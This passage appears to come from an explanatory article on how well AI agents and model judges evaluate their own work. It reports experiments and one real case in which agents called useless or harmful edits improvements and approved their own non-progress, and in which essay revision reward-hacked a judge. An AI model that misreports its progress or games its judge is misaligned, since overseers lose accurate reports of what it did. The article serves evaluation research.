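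A gate decided whether each edit stayed. If it rejected an edit, the system restored the last accepted version and gave the agent the reason. The three gates, described earlier, were the agent's own claim, a stronger model that also saw its past verdicts, and measured sign-ups, which had to rise for an edit to be accepted. The stronger model's instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that slow a page down. Park and Choi ran each gate three times, with six edits per run.

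The agent called all 54 edits improvements, but 56 percent were useless or harmful. The published rates imply these counts for each gate's 18 edits:

| Gate | Useless or harmful edits accepted | Improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

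The sign-up figures are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3. Every gate let through some large early improvements, and the results differed mainly after that. In one run without an outside gate, the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an extra input field and a testimonial. Sign-ups fell to 91 while the agent reported three more improvements. Park and Choi call this a progress mirage.

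The stronger judge accepted nine edits, four of which lowered sign-ups. It also rejected three of the eight real improvements, so making it stricter would not have fixed the problem. It gave sensible reasons for its mistakes. It approved a redesigned page header as clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected the removal of an email verification step because this would bring in unverified accounts, and many real businesses would agree, but measured sign-ups rose by 7.

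It is hard to tell from only 18 edits how good the judge was. A gate that accepted nine of them at random would do at least as well about 32 percent of the time. The results are compatible with a judge no better than chance and with a moderately useful one.

### When success is visible in the work

Park and Choi also ran a test that could have refuted their explanation. They gave the same judge a page with five written requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. Anyone could check all five by reading the files. The judge now accepted every edit that met an additional requirement and rejected every edit that did not. The agent's own claims were still no use for deciding which edits to accept, since half of the edits accepted on that basis achieved nothing.

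The judge's errors on the first task therefore came largely from missing information. It could count the words on a page, but the files had no data on how users would react to them. Likewise, the shop's judge can check a reply against the returns policy, but it can't determine from the text whether a friendlier greeting brings customers back.

The gate that measured sign-ups might also have helped by showing the agent how much each edit had gained or lost. In three further runs, Park and Choi withheld those numbers and told the agent only whether the edit had passed. Final sign-ups averaged 110 instead of 113, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the gate's pass/fail decisions.

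The experiment has serious limits. It used one agent model, one open-ended task and three repetitions per gate. The measured gate's three runs ended at 130, 117 and 92 sign-ups, a spread wide enough that the gate's lead over the judge could be chance. The measured gate never accepted a wrong edit, but only because the same measurement decided which edits to accept and which counted as improvements. The simulated market also responded instantly and without noise. Real sign-ups vary from day to day, so a gate that accepts every rise would sometimes accept a harmful edit. The agent's customer praise might have helped if the simulated users had been set up differently.

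Park and Choi also changed a definition after registering their plan. They had first counted an accepted edit as a false success only if it left sign-ups exactly the same. By that definition, all three gates would have had a false-success rate of zero, because the bad edits they accepted lowered sign-ups. Including harmful edits is reasonable, and Park and Choi report both versions, but the main result does not follow the original plan.

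The idea for the experiment came from a real consumer website that an agent had run for about six weeks. The agent's loop approved its own work whenever a cycle produced a new analysis. It completed 61 cycles and approved all 57 that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the lack of progress, but writing about it counted as a new analysis and therefore as success. After the operators tied approval to real results and gave the decision to a separate program, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is one case without a comparison group, so the switch may have had other causes.

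### Essays that pleased only their judge

Scores and quality can also diverge when a model revises a text repeatedly. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used 23 college application essays written by people. Five times per essay, GPT-3.5 scored the text and suggested improvements, then rewrote it in the role of author. Three people rated each version without seeing the others, using the same instructions as the model.

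The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions went on, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while the human scores stopped rising and finally fell. Only the scores for grammar and punctuation kept improving with both. The judge and the author may have shared misunderstandings of what makes an essay vivid or original.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 score the stored essays again, one at a time, without the conversation that had produced them. These scores stayed close to the human ones. In this direct test of re-scoring, the same model with the same instructions was a better judge when it could not see the earlier versions and its own advice.

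The gap between the judge's scores and human ratings was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but human ratings of its essays rose towards the end. Both models are old, so the result may not carry over to current ones.

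### High scores for code that cannot run

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, found that a judge's headline score can fail to reflect a large decline in the quality of a model's answers. The study repeated an evaluation of small Qwen models, including one trained on a language-model judge's verdicts, on 421 programming problems. In the original run, 0.42 percent of that model's answers were empty or had Python syntax errors. When Fetanat generated new answers with the released model, 66.90 percent were empty or had such errors, usually because of an extra or mismatched bracket.

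A larger Qwen model judged the code by reading it. The main score was the share of problems for which this judge approved at least one of 32 answers. The score fell only from 96.67 to 93.95 percent, partly because the judge was lenient, approving 61 percent of the invalid answers and 83 percent of the valid ones.

The other part is the score itself. Even if each answer had only an independent 10 percent chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in 32 would be

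1 − 0.9³² = 0.966

or about 97 percent. With one attempt per problem, the judge put the damaged model 16 points below the original Qwen model. With 128 attempts, the gap was 0.7 points. Tests that ran the code still showed a gap of 15.9 points.

The study did not test the effects of judge-based training. A model trained on test results broke down in the same way, with 63 percent invalid answers, and Fetanat could not find the cause. The fault may lie in the released files or in how the software loaded them. The study also did not re-score the original answers, so a change in the judge could explain some of the small drop. It does show that a quick external check can reveal what a judge misses, since Python's own syntax check would have exposed the problem immediately.

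External checks can also be wrong. Some of the problems did not specify the function name the tests expected, so the tests rejected correct code that used a different name. When Fetanat supplied the names, the original Qwen model's success rate on those problems, with 128 attempts each, rose from 12 to 79 percent.

### A test with four versions of the agent

None of these experiments changed only whether an agent's stored scores received an update. The shop could test this as follows:

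1. Set aside several hundred customer emails that neither the agent nor any judge will see during learning.
2. Make four copies of the agent with the same memory bank. Leave the first scores alone in one copy. Re-score the other three banks with the agent's own model, with another judge and with an external check, such as the shop's record of refused returns.
3. Give every copy the same new emails in the same order and the same budget for model calls. Repeat the re-scoring after each batch.
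4. Freeze the memory banks and have each copy answer the emails set aside. People who know the shop's policies mark the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.
5. Repeat the whole test with the emails in a different order.

A fifth copy with the agent's own scores shuffled among the stored replies would be useful. If it did as well as the copy with the real self-scores, the benefit would come from having a memory rather than from the scores.

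All the judges should also score one common set of stored replies with human labels. In Park and Choi's experiment, each gate saw different edits, so one gate may have had an easier set. The shop should calculate two error rates for each judge:

wrong acceptance rate = wrong replies accepted / all wrong replies  
wrong rejection rate = correct replies rejected / all correct replies

The wrong acceptance rate is the share of wrong replies that the judge accepts, so it measures the judge's leniency. The share of accepted replies that are wrong also depends on how good the agent is. A judge with the error rates from the sign-up experiment would accept 40 percent of bad edits and reject 37.5 percent of good ones. If 800 of 1,000 edits are improvements, it accepts 500 good edits and 80 bad ones, so 14 percent of the accepted edits are bad. If only 200 are improvements, it accepts 125 good edits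 and 320 bad ones, so 72 percent of the accepted edits are bad. A single combined figure would also not distinguish a judge that approves everything from one that rejects everything.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Scores in the memory bank | Agent's average score for its own test answers | Wrong replies accepted | Correct replies rejected | Correct test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
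| First scores only | 7.6 | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Re-scored by the agent's own model | 8.3 | 48% | 9% | 71% |
| Re-scored by another judge | 7.5 | 30% | 14% | 75% |
| Re-scored with an external check | 7.7 | 10% | 4% | 80% |

Here the agent rates its own work highest after re-scoring its own memory, but it answers hardly any more emails correctly. The other judge catches more wrong replies but also rejects more good ones, and the agent still benefits. If the second row had matched the fourth, self-evaluation would have been good enough for this job, and the shop could have stopped paying for the external check.

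Detecting a small difference requires a large test. If two copies differ by 5 percentage points in accuracy, and 15 percent of emails get a correct answer from one copy but not the other, the shop needs about 460 emails for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each copy answered a different set of emails, the shop would need about 1,250 per copy. Neither test could reliably detect the one-point difference between the first two rows.

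More emails do not replace more runs, because an early mistake in memory can affect everything that follows. If every gate in the sign-up experiment varied between runs as much as the one gate whose variation was measured, confirming the 26-point lead over the judge would take about nine runs per gate instead of three.

The final marks should come from a different check than the one that re-scored the memory. Otherwise the copy with the re-scored memory has an unfair advantage, and any fault in the check goes unnoticed, as when the sign-up counter rewarded unverified accounts. The test should also run for several rounds of learning. In the first table, both agents answer 69 percent of questions correctly after one round, and the one whose judge repeats its mistakes falls behind only in later rounds.
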